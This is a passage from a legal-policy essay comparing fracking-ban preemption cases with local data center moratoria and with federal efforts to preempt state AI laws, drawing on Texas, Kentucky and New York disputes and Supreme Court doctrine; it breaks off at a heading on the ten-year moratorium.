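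In *How Local Is Local?* (2015), Fershee, a law professor at West Virginia University, argued that each state should decide how much power its towns have. He praised the New York ruling because the towns had studied the question before acting and the legislature could still overrule them, but he thought Pennsylvania's protection of local vetoes fell short of Spence's ideal. He also noted that a town with a veto may refuse drilling that the state allows but may not permit drilling that the state forbids. Kansal and Field found that some New York localities wanted the power to go ahead with drilling during the statewide pause.

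Anyone who consistently believes in local control should find this one-way rule awkward. The best defense is that a town that wrongly refuses wells costs owners money, some of which they can recover later, while a town that wrongly accepts them may harm children in the next town. That reasoning supports a floor, at least for distances from homes and the handling of waste. It is weaker when a town above a rich reservoir bans all drilling, because the lost royalties may be large and most of the people who lose out cannot vote there.

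Compensation would make a floor easier for both sides to accept, and Pennsylvania has provided a form of it since 2012 through its impact fee on wells. The 2025 bill would penalize municipalities with rules like Cecil's by withholding those fees. Cecil would lose payments for wells that are already running, even though its residents would still live beside them.

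## Applying the tests to local data center bans

A data center is a building full of computer servers, and the largest ones, which train and run AI models, can use as much electricity as a city. When a town tries to keep one out, its lawyers face the same questions as with a gas well: whether the town has the power to act, how state law is worded, whether the restriction conflicts with that law, and what form the restriction takes. The main legal difference is that most states have no agency that licenses data centers as the Railroad Commission of Texas licenses wells, so a developer often has no state permit to cite against a local ban.

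### How far the limits have spread

By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction, according to the E&E News article *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Most of the measures were pauses to give officials time to write standards. In one week that September, eight local governments approved new pauses, according to the weekly industry newsletter *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026). Their stated lengths ranged from 120 days in Woodburn, Oregon, to 18 months in Lima, Ohio, far shorter than the five-year fracking moratorium that Fort Collins, Colorado, lost in court.

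Voters have been at least as hostile to data centers as officials. In April 2026, Festus, Missouri, swore in four council members who had campaigned against data centers and unseated incumbents (Sewell and Quinn 2026, *Where legislatures lag, local officials are stopping data centers altogether*). On November 3, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that Ballotpedia counted. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them (Giella 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

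Residents complain mainly about electricity demand, water, noise, air pollution and the loss of farmland. In Hood County, Texas, a local organizer told KTTZ, in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026), that residents already had to drill deeper and deeper wells to reach water. Some activists also oppose AI itself, but Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that motive almost absent from state bills. Local drafters would be wise to leave it out too, because zoning is easiest to defend when it addresses a building's effects on its neighbors.

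### Texas counties and the missing power

Hill County, a rural county south of Fort Worth, adopted a pause of up to one year on May 12, 2026, by three votes to two. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) says the county judge, who presides over the commissioners, called the pause illegal and then voted for it. The county attorney told the commissioners he did not believe they had the authority to adopt it.

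The developer RCM Hill has contracts to buy more than 800 acres there for a 1,235-megawatt data center, which would use roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. It sued in federal court on May 27, claiming more than $100 million in damages. On June 4 the commissioners unanimously dropped the pause and adopted a checklist of requirements for developers, as Goldenstein (2026) reported in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*.

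The county's difficulty was at the first step, because a Texas county has only the powers that state law grants it, and RCM Hill argued that no law let a county halt construction. The Texas Attorney General's office had already taken a similar view of a proposed county pause on solar farms. In *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), the office found that counties could set rules for roads and traffic and could "enforce" laws that protect public health. But it read "enforce" to mean carrying out existing laws, so this power did not let a county write new ones.

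Robert Paterson, a planning professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was more optimistic. He told The Texas Tribune that the state lacked a good test case, and that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and the county wanted to study risks to health and safety. Those features would help a city whose pause allegedly conflicted with state law, but they can't give a county authority it doesn't have. A county's best hope is a statute other than the road and health provisions, the only ones the attorney general's 2023 opinion covered.

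Even a short pause can do lasting damage because of how Texas allocates grid capacity. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, planned to study large projects in one batch. By July 10, each developer had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval, or needed none. RCM Hill said the pause made this impossible and could delay the project by a year or more. The ERCOT rule could also help a Texas city if a developer claimed that state electricity law displaced the city's zoning. The city could respond that the rule treats local approval as something a developer must obtain.

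Commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, rejected a data center moratorium 3–2 in February, shortly after learning that two state lawmakers had urged the attorney general to investigate counties that tried to impose one, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*. In June they approved a project called Comanche Circle without conditions after its developer threatened to sue, as Arauz Peña (2026) reported in *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*.

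The county then won a narrower case. Two companies claimed that their projects had been approved automatically because officials missed a 30-day deadline. In July a judge dismissed the suit after the county argued that a "concept plan" was not a type of plan the deadline covered. The companies appealed, according to *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*, by the advocacy group Texas Policy Research. Hood had relied on a chapter of state law that gives planning authority to certain counties. The ruling lets the county take longer to review an application but doesn't give it the power to ban data centers.

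Austin County, west of Houston, adopted its own pause in July, according to the policy tracking firm MultiState. That pause is likely to fail if a developer sues, unless a court finds a source of legal authority that the attorney general overlooked.

### San Marcos and the power of a home rule city

Texas cities can zone, and those with more than 5,000 residents can adopt home rule. San Marcos became the first Texas city to prohibit new data centers, using its zoning power. State Senator Paul Bettencourt, one of the two lawmakers who had opposed Hood County's pause, told The Texas Tribune that the ban violated two state laws and promised a challenge.

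One of the laws, House Bill 2559 of 2025, restricts cities' power to halt certain kinds of development indefinitely. It supports only a modest argument against San Marcos, because the city adopted a permanent zoning rule instead of a pause. The other, a 2023 law that opponents call the "Death Star" law, stops cities from regulating in fields that certain state codes occupy, unless another statute authorizes them. Texas statutes have long authorized cities to zone, so San Marcos has a good reply to that law too. House Bill 40, which ended Denton's fracking ban, does not apply because it covers only oil and gas.

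Bettencourt also said a city may not use zoning to ban something everywhere within its limits. Pennsylvania would require a town to justify such a ban, while New York let Dryden exclude drilling from every district. If San Marcos goes to court, the ban's citywide reach is probably the developer's best argument. A city can weaken that argument by allowing small data centers or leaving one industrial district open.

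### Projects that already have permits

Local limits often come too late to stop the project that prompted them, as Denton found when a driller with older state permits ignored the city's 1,200-foot setback. Trenton, in southwestern Ohio, amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district. That December it gave a zoning certificate to Prologis, a developer that plans a 250-megawatt data center. In November 2026, about 80 percent of voters approved a charter amendment against data centers that need more than 25 megawatts.

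Prologis sued in federal court on November 12, arguing that it had a vested right to finish a project on which it had spent more than $42 million. Precedent favors the company on this point. Ohio's Supreme Court held in 1960, in *Gibson v. City of Oberlin*, that a city could not refuse a building permit by changing its zoning after the owner had properly applied. On the day Prologis sued, planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data center under the city's old zoning because the developers had applied before new rules took effect in October. The cap may still hold for future projects, because Prologis's strongest argument concerns its own permits.

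Some towns avoid this dispute by exempting existing projects. Lima exempted a Google facility already under construction, and Statesville, North Carolina, exempted a project near Interstate 40. Others, such as Foley, Alabama, and Woodburn, adopted their pauses before anyone had applied, so a developer would struggle to show that the pause had caused it a loss. For the same reason, nobody could get a ruling on Monterey County's fracking ban.

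Developers in several states have sued in federal court over data center pauses, claiming that they violate due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. In an early ruling, a California judge ruled against Imperial County's emergency pause because the county had too little evidence of a current and immediate threat to the public, as Dodd (2026) reported in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*. California law requires that finding for an emergency pause, so the case was decided on the evidence. Colorado's court, by contrast, had refused to consider Longmont's evidence on fracking. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's suit, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what property it was defending, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The company may file again.

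### Woodford County, Kentucky

In September 2026, Woodford County became the first Kentucky county to permanently ban data center construction, by a unanimous vote of its governing body, the fiscal court. The county also restricted landfills and large battery storage, which supports an argument that it is protecting its land from heavy uses rather than singling out one industry. Woodford, a county of horse farms next to Lexington, is a farming and tourist community like Middlefield, New York, whose drilling ban survived.

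Woodford is in a stronger position than Hill County because Kentucky's county home rule statute lists planning and zoning among a fiscal court's powers. But a county must zone in the way the state's planning chapter prescribes, so a ban passed as an ordinary ordinance would be easier to challenge than one written into the zoning regulations.

A developer would then need a state law that displaces the ban. Kentucky offers tax breaks to large data centers, and a company could argue that the ban obstructs a state policy of attracting them. The Colorado Supreme Court reasoned this way about fracking, but it relied on detailed state drilling rules. A tax break makes a project cheaper but does not authorize it on any particular site. Unless a state siting law covers data centers, the fracking cases favor the county.

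The risk comes from Kentucky's legislature, where Republicans control both chambers and can override the Democratic governor's veto with a simple majority of all members. A permanent countywide ban is also the kind of limit most likely to provoke them, as Denton's ban provoked the Texas legislature. Limits like those in North Little Rock, Arkansas, would give legislators less reason to act. That city confines data center campuses to one industrial zone and requires each developer to show that its project won't strain local water and power.

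### New York, where the state acted

New York has a statewide data center pause, which Governor Kathy Hochul had announced by mid-July 2026. Aton reported that other governors and legislators had been reluctant to follow her. New York's fracking ban also began as a statewide pause.

Town limits on data centers are probably safer in New York than almost anywhere else. Under the Dryden ruling, a developer would need a state law that clearly displaces zoning, and developers lack even a supersession clause like the one the drilling companies invoked. The state is most likely to override a town on power supply. New York has a separate siting process for large power plants, and the state board that runs it may set aside local rules it finds unreasonably burdensome. A developer that builds its own large plant could use that process to overcome the town's objections to the plant, though not to the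 data center itself.

A local ban does not conflict with a state pause, since a developer can obey both. But a town that wants a data center cannot exempt it from a state pause that covers it. Massena, on the St. Lawrence River, voted down a local pause in September, which removed a local obstacle to a 400-megawatt project but would not protect the project from such a state pause.

Towns that want a lasting limit should still write one into their zoning, because a later governor could lift the pause. The fracking precedent may be a poor guide to whether the state will make the pause permanent, because data centers already operate in New York, while gas companies had no high-volume wells there to defend.

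### What legislatures and Congress have done

State legislatures mostly turned against data centers in 2026. Bernard, who tracks data center bills for an environmental justice group, counted 473 in state legislatures and Congress, about 420 of which addressed or investigated the problems data centers cause. Legislatures had enacted 47 by the end of July, including 16 that imposed new regulations and nine that cut back existing incentives. Some bills told local governments how to impose pauses, authorized or required them to regulate data centers through zoning, or offered them model ordinances.

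*Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, concluded that state preemption was unlikely to rescue the industry. States have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, but they were joining towns in "one crackdown" on data centers. The bill counts support that judgment for 2026.

West Virginia, however, had already overridden local limits. House Bill 2014, signed in April 2025, bars counties and cities from adopting or enforcing rules that limit data center projects the state has certified. Like Louisiana's drilling law, it bars local rules based on their effect, so a town can't avoid it by calling its rule zoning. Weirton's 2026 victory over a gas driller would not help the city against a certified data center. As passed, the law also sent most of the property tax from those projects to the state and other counties, leaving the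 host community with less reason to accept one.

| Measure | Effect on local limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia House Bill 2014 (2025) | Overrides them for certified projects | In force |
| Texas House Bill 2559 (2025) | Restricts cities' pauses on certain development | In force |
| Maine pause bill (2026) | None directly; a state pause | Passed by the legislature, vetoed in April |
| New York pause (2026) | None directly; the state's halt adds to them | Announced by mid-July |
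| Federal executive order (July 2025) | None; aims to speed up federal permits | Issued |
| Senator Tom Cotton's bill | None; reduces federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power | Proposed |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | None directly; a nationwide pause until Congress passes AI safety and labor laws | Introduced |

Texas could change its law in 2027. Texas Policy Research wants the legislature to clarify which powers cities and counties have, and complains of the same "patchwork" that Governor Abbott cited against Denton. Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers when Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban. But the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, is a Democrat, and a Democrat will also take over the attorney general's office, according to The Texas Tribune. Hood and Delta counties asked that office in early 2026 whether a county may impose a pause,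 according to the Texas Secretary of State's official register.

Support for the industry is stronger in Washington. In August, President Trump said that communities that refuse data centers would end up "backwards and poor". But a faster federal permit does not replace local zoning approval, so neither the executive order nor Cotton's bill would help a developer in Woodford County.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gives Congress a model for going further. It left the siting of cell towers to local zoning but set limits. A local government may not effectively prohibit wireless service, must decide within a reasonable time, and must give written reasons supported by substantial evidence. It also may not reject a tower over the health effects of radio waves if the tower meets federal standards. A similar law for data centers would end outright bans but leave towns some control over location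 and noise, much as House Bill 40 did for drilling.

### Where data centers differ from wells

A town's fracking ban may strand the gas beneath it, but a data center can usually be built elsewhere. The state as a whole may therefore lose little when one town refuses a data center, which weakens the argument for uniform rules that persuaded the Colorado Supreme Court. Moving can still set a developer back a year, because its place in ERCOT's batch is tied to a particular site.

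Data centers may also move to places with less power to refuse them. At least 248 are planned in Texas, nearly half of them outside city limits, compared with only 12 percent of existing ones, according to Martinez, Tauber and colleagues (2026) in *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*. Cheap land may explain much of the shift, but a city that bans data centers could still end up with one just beyond its boundary, as Erie, Colorado, may end up with the Draco wells.

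Local pauses on data centers have spread so fast that the Colorado court's worry about cities copying each other's bans has more support here than it did for fracking. A legislature could fairly treat the combined effect of these pauses as a matter for the state.

The property claims are weaker than those against fracking bans because no separate mineral owner loses the whole value of an asset. In Hill County, RCM Hill had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land that the county mostly appraised at $7,100. Without the data center, the sellers would lose roughly $74 million on 800 acres but still own farmland at its old value. RCM Hill argued that its contracts would become worth less than nothing, but that loss is measured against a price that only a data center could justify. A court weighing a takings claim would also ask whether it was reasonable to expect that use. The company's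 best evidence that it was is a letter from the county judge saying that the county had no zoning and required no building permit.

A gas well also pays royalties to owners who may live far away, while a data center usually pays local property tax. A town that refuses a data center therefore gives up much of the money itself, which makes its choice easier to respect. Electricity is the main cost that spreads beyond the town, because a data center's demand can raise costs for customers across a utility's territory. A town has no good way to prevent that, so the state or federal government should set the rules on who pays for new power lines and plants.

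The legal position may change as states adopt their own standards for data centers' noise, water or power use, because developers could use those standards to make the kind of preemption argument that defeated Longmont's ban. Towns that support a bill setting such standards should ask for a savings clause that names zoning and says whether local rules may be stricter than the state's.

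## Checking what carries over from cities and states to states and Congress

A city that restricts data centers is in much the same legal position as a city that banned fracking, because its state can usually overrule it by statute. A state that regulates AI is in a stronger position against Congress, which did not create the states and cannot take away their power to make laws. Any use of the fracking rulings in a dispute over a state AI law has to allow for these differences.

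| Question | A state and its cities | Congress and the states |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the lower government's power come from? | The state constitution and statutes | The state's own sovereignty |
| What may the higher government legislate on? | Almost anything its constitution does not forbid | Only subjects the U.S. Constitution lists |
| May it simply forbid lower governments to legislate? | Usually | No, it has to regulate private conduct |
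| May it order lower officials to run its programs? | Usually | No, but it can pay them to |
| Do effects outside the lower government's territory count against a law? | Yes, in Colorado | Not enough alone to invalidate it |
| What does it take to pass an override? | Usually a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature | The same from the president and Congress, but usually 60 Senate votes |

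### How Congress displaces a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it over contrary state law. A federal statute can displace state law only if it is valid, so it must rest on one of Congress's listed powers. Most federal AI laws can easily meet this requirement because companies sell AI across state lines and Congress may regulate interstate commerce.

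Where states have traditionally regulated a subject, courts apply a presumption against preemption. They assume that Congress did not mean to displace state laws unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". New York's highest court applied a similar rule when it upheld Dryden's drilling ban, requiring a clear expression of intent to preempt even though the drilling law had an express preemption clause. But since 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court has declined to apply the federal presumption to statutes with such a clause, and has relied on the clause's plain wording instead. A state defending an AI law against an express federal preemption clause may not get the benefit of the presumption.

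Congress also may not commandeer the states, meaning it may not order them to pass laws or run federal programs. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), it applied the same principle to an order not to legislate, striking down a 1992 federal law that barred most states from authorizing sports betting. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a valid preemption provision must regulate private actors, not states.

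A state legislature can usually forbid its cities to pass certain laws, but in Murphy v. NCAA, the sports betting case, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not do this to New Jersey. The Ohio ruling on towing companies is a partial exception to the states' power over their cities.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a historical study for the Carnegie Endowment, interprets *Murphy* to mean that Congress may not bar state laws in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private conduct there. That may overstate the rule. In *Murphy*, Alito accepted the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services, because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of those laws. Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws could argue that it gives AI developers a similar right, even without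 federal AI rules. But airlines kept some federal duties, so a moratorium without any federal rules would look more like the betting law in *Murphy*.

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that a ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred state laws even if they did not conflict with federal law. Field preemption routinely does the same. The lack of federal rules for companies is a better objection, but a drafter can largely avoid it by giving developers some federal duties and an explicit federal right.

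### Money and executive orders

Congress can offer states money on condition that they change their laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed drinking under 21. The Court required Congress to state such conditions clearly and relate them to the purpose of the grant. In 2012 the Court found that a threat to cut off all of a state's Medicaid money was coercive. The highway penalty was less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget, while federal Medicaid money made up more than 10 percent of the average state's budget.

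In 2025, senators tied a version of the AI moratorium to new broadband grants, according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025). Unlike preemption, a grant condition lets a state keep its law if it refuses the money. Pennsylvania's 2025 bill to withhold gas impact fees from towns with strict setbacks would work similarly, although the state could also override those towns directly.

An executive order alone does not preempt state law. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president who wants to override a state needs authority from one of them. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to rehear the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not displace Texas's limits on repeated appeals. The Court has, however,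 let some international agreements that presidents made without the Senate override state law.

A president can still order the Justice Department to sue a state or ask agencies to write rules. An agency's rule can displace state law only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. A federal trial court struck down the Interior Department's 2015 fracking rule because it found that Congress had not given the department authority to regulate fracking. An agency also needs authority from Congress to attach new conditions to a grant.

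Both states and Congress can override city AI rules. The 2025 moratorium covered any "state or political subdivision", so it would have applied to city ordinances. Congress has more difficulty protecting a city from its own state. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal law against barring "any entity" from offering telecommunications did not stop Missouri from barring its own cities from doing so. A federal savings clause for local AI rules should therefore say explicitly whether states may still override them.

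### When a state's law reaches beyond its borders

Even if Congress has passed no law on a subject, the Constitution limits what states may do to interstate commerce. This limit, which courts call the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops a state from favoring its own businesses over those of other states. Under a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a court may also strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

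The Supreme Court considered how far a state's rules may reach in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against other states, but argued that it was invalid because it controlled farming outside California. No justice accepted that this alone would make a state law invalid.

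The justices ruled 5–4 that the producers could not continue with their claim under *Pike*. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral views. Four justices would have let the claim go ahead, so a court may still hear a developer's challenge to a state AI law if the developer has solid evidence of the law's costs.

The *Longmont* court, by contrast, counted effects on royalty owners elsewhere as a reason to treat fracking as partly the state's concern. A state AI law's out-of-state effects are mainly an argument to make to Congress. A requirement to test every model sold in California would resemble the pork law, because it would reach developers elsewhere only through their California sales. A law that governed how a Texas company trained a model it never offered in California would probably fail in court.

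### A halt on nuclear plants

Federal courts have considered state bans on activities that federal law licenses or promotes. The case closest to a fracking ban is the Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976 California stopped certifying new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, and all nine justices upheld the halt.

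The Court read the Atomic Energy Act as giving the federal government control over radiation safety while leaving states to decide whether they need a power plant, what it may cost and where it may go. A halt "grounded in safety concerns" would therefore have been invalid. California said its reason was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down.

The utilities doubted the state's stated purpose, and they had some evidence. The halt was an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have imposed a similar bar because of the danger to Californians. But a legislative committee had described the waste problem as "largely economic", and the justices accepted the stated purpose. They said that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that California could have stopped each plant by refusing it a certificate on economic grounds.

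The utilities also argued that the federal regulator had already decided to keep licensing reactors despite the waste problem. The Court answered that a license showed only that a plant was safe. It did not show that the plant was worth building or oblige anyone to build it. But local governments in Ohio and West Virginia lost because they refused what the state had licensed. The main difference is that Congress had preserved state control over electricity. The Court also accepted that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs", whereas Colorado's court had given great weight to the state's goal of producing oil and gas.

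Congress had also considered ending the halt itself. In 1982 the Senate adopted language declaring that a federal waste law satisfied any legal requirement for approved disposal technology, but the final bill left it out, and the Court would not read it back into the law. States could make a similar argument from the Senate's removal of the AI moratorium from a 2025 budget bill, although the Court warned against inferring much from what Congress fails to do.

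### A uranium ban and the question of motive

Virginia banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine the country's largest deposit, at Coles Hill, sued. The company argued that Virginia's real concern was radiation from milling the ore and storing the waste, which federal law regulates. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), six Supreme Court justices upheld the ban, but no opinion had a majority.

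- Gorsuch, with two colleagues, wrote that federal power begins only after uranium leaves the ground, and that courts should generally ask what a state did, not why.
- Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also with two colleagues, agreed that the ban was valid whatever its purpose but thought Gorsuch's warnings about motive went further than the case required.
- Chief Justice John Roberts and two others dissented. In The Regulatory Review's account, they thought Virginia could not regulate mining with the purpose and effect of indirectly regulating milling and waste.

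Motive can matter most when a state law comes close to something the federal government controls. Gorsuch distinguished the nuclear case on that ground, because only the federal government may regulate how companies build reactors. Courts in fracking cases rarely asked about motive, though a Pennsylvania court did in the Oakmont case.

A state legislature should write its reasons for an AI law into the bill. If Congress takes over regulating the safety of advanced models, a state rule on AI in classrooms will be easier to defend when the legislative record is about how children learn than when it repeats federal concerns about dangerous models. Officials can't just invent a reason, because other statements in the record may contradict it.

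### Berkeley's gas ban

In 2019 Berkeley, California, banned gas pipes in new buildings. A restaurant association sued under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, a 1975 law that sets efficiency standards for appliances. Once a federal standard covers a product, the act displaces any state or local regulation "concerning" its energy use. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban in *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2023, amended 2024). It reasoned that the act protects people's ability to use covered appliances where they install them, and that people can't use gas appliances in a building without gas pipes.

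Eight judges of that court dissented when it refused to rehear the case. Berkeley repealed its ban, according to Courthouse News, and Grist reported that other cities withdrew or delayed similar laws.

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit have since disagreed. Federal trial judges upheld restrictions on gas appliances in New York, and judges in Maryland and Washington, D.C., took the same view of the federal law in March 2026. In *Ass'n of Contracting Plumbers v. City of New York* (2026), the Second Circuit upheld both New York City's and New York State's bans on fossil-fuel appliances in new buildings. It noted that the act defines "energy use" as a figure from a standardized test, set before an appliance is installed. New York's laws regulate the type of energy an appliance uses, not the amount.

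The court also doubted that Congress meant to put ordinary local rules at risk. If a ban on a product "set" its energy use to zero, the federal law could override New York City's old ban on indoor kerosene heaters or a zoning rule that kept furnaces out of a neighborhood. The court cited a 1988 ruling that federal construction standards for mobile homes did not stop a city from excluding the homes from certain districts.

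The Justice Department supported the challengers in the New York City case. The court denied a rehearing in August 2026, and on November 13 the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Mulhern Gas Co. v. Mosley* page.

The Ninth Circuit has since limited the Berkeley ruling. In *Rinnai America Corp. v. SCAQMD* (2026), it upheld, 2–1, a Los Angeles-area rule phasing out gas water heaters and boilers that emit any nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The majority called Berkeley a "very narrow" decision and relied on the region's duty under the Clean Air Act to meet federal smog limits. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he thought the effect on gas appliances was the same in both cases. The challengers asked for a rehearing that August (Rinnai America's *Plaintiffs–Appellants' Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026)).

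A federal AI law that displaced state rules "concerning" AI models could produce the same dispute over one connecting word. Its drafters could reduce that risk by defining that word and listing examples of state laws that survive.

### Where rules and how rules for AI

The distinction between rules about where drilling happens and rules about how it is done, which saved New York's town bans, is harder to apply to AI. A well has a fixed site, so a town's ban keeps the noise and trucks away from the people who voted for it. Companies train an AI model in one place and offer it everywhere. A state that banned training within its borders would avoid the data centers, but its residents would still use models trained elsewhere. For AI, the closest equivalent of a drilling site is the place where someone uses the model.

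Portland, Oregon, has a rule of this kind. Its city code restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions such as unlocking a personal device, but does not tell developers how to build the software. A state could similarly keep AI out of certain school lessons or stop landlords from using it to screen tenants. Rules on testing, audits and model design are "how" rules, because they require developers to change their products or their work.

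The table sorts some possible AI rules. The comparisons are inferences from the drilling cases, and no court has decided any of them.

| AI rule | Closest drilling rule | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI grading in elementary schools | Zoning that excludes wells from a district | Nothing |
| Employers must tell applicants when AI screens them | Conditions on nearby nuisances | Little or nothing |
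| Employers may use only hiring tools that pass a bias audit | Local approval of each well | Possibly redesign the tool |
| State agencies may buy only models that pass a security test | Terms in a lease of city land | Pass the test or give up the contracts |
| Developers must test models for dangerous abilities before release | Standards for lining a well | Change how it develops models |
| Nobody may offer a certain model in the state | A town-wide drilling ban | Block users in the state |

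State purchasing has extra protection from preemption because a government that buys a product generally acts like any other customer. But in 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate. A security requirement for the state's own records is therefore less likely to be preempted than a refusal to buy from any company whose models the state dislikes.

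A statewide ban on a model is the hardest case. Dryden's ban counted as zoning even though it covered the whole town, so a state could argue that its ban only decides where people may use the product. But if the ban applies because the model failed a safety test, it works like a "how" rule. The Second Circuit's reasoning suggests asking whether a state law relies on the same measure that federal law regulates. If Congress set a test for dangerous abilities, a state ban on models with low scores on that test would be vulnerable, but a ban on AI grading would probably stand whatever the model's score.

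Rules about how AI is developed also spread across state lines more easily. Suppose one state requires an audit that costs a developer $5 million a year, and making a separate version for that state would cost $8 million. The developer will audit one version and sell it everywhere, so people in other states share the costs and benefits of a rule they had no vote on. If the separate version cost only $2 million, most of the effect would stay in the state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), a commentary, reports critics' complaint that California's market power lets it set national standards this way, and the opposing view that local officials see harms from AI in schools, hiring and housing first.

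### Testing the Carnegie study against the fracking record

Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar division for AI. They think the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of large models, since a few companies build them at great expense for a national market. States are better placed to regulate many uses, such as mortgage decisions. They cite a New York University count in which 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Most of the laws dealt with particular uses, and 22 states passed laws against AI-generated child abuse images or other nonconsensual sexual images.

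They find that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws for one of three reasons: to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single outlier state, or to use federal expertise. They also find that Congress usually replaces state rules with federal ones and seldom takes over a whole subject. It tends to act after state rules begin to conflict but before they become entrenched.

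Car pollution fits this pattern. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers told other states that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania considered rules of their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits but allowed California to seek waivers. The appliance law behind the Berkeley dispute has a similar history. In the 1980s the Energy Department declined to set efficiency standards and let states set their own. Manufacturers then negotiated national standards with an environmental group, and Congress enacted them in 1987.

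The fracking record supports some of these findings and weakens others.

- **Replacement.** Texas and Oklahoma already had agencies that regulated wells, so overriding local bans did not leave drilling unregulated. But neither override gave neighbors a new state protection in place of the local rules it removed.
- **Timing.** Texas reacted to a single city's ban, much as Congress reacted to Vermont's law on labels for genetically modified food, which it overrode less than a month after the law took effect in 2016. Neither resembles the slow buildup of state car rules.
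- **A national market.** Fu and Phillips-Robins say that differing laws alone do not justify preemption. Colorado's court and the Texas legislature asked for less.
- **Scope.** Texas and Oklahoma also left cities part of the subject, while Pennsylvania's much broader Act 13 failed in court.

The study is limited because it concentrates on technologies for which Congress did act. For example, every state has a law requiring companies to report data breaches, and Congress has never replaced these laws with a general federal one. A full count of such cases might show that industries often operate under differing state rules.

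The study advises Congress to proceed in steps and correct the boundary between state and federal authority as it learns. Bullock agrees and compares AI with electricity. Cities regulated electricity first, states began taking over in 1907, and Congress began regulating part of it in 1935. Nobody in the 1880s could have guessed which level should license electricians and which should oversee sales between states. Bullock would preempt only narrow categories of state law that match the federal rules Congress adopts, but admits that a polarized Congress may find it difficult to legislate repeatedly.

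That difficulty is the main reason to be careful with the comparison. State legislatures responded to the *Longmont* and Monterey rulings within three years. Congress broadened the preemption clause in the appliance law in 1987 and has made only minor changes to it since, though courts now disagree about whether it protects gas stoves. A mistake in a federal AI preemption clause could also remain in place for decades.

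## Applying the tests to federal AI preemption

Congress has not passed a general law displacing state AI laws. Since May 2025, members of Congress, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, have tried or proposed to displace or weaken those laws seven times. None of these efforts has become a statute.

| Date | Measure | Legal form | Effect on state AI laws | Status in December 2026 |
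|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year federal moratorium | Clause in a budget bill | Stops states enforcing most of them | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | President's order to agencies | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Advice to Congress | None unless Congress acts | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of a House bill | Bars rules on developing models for three years | Narrowed into the FRONTIER Act |
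| July 2026 | FTC policy statement | Agency's view of existing law | Treats some as in conflict with federal law | Proposed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | House bill | Bars three kinds of rule for developers | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| September 2026 | Senate bill | Negotiators' draft | Overrides them | Draft |

### The ten-year moratorium

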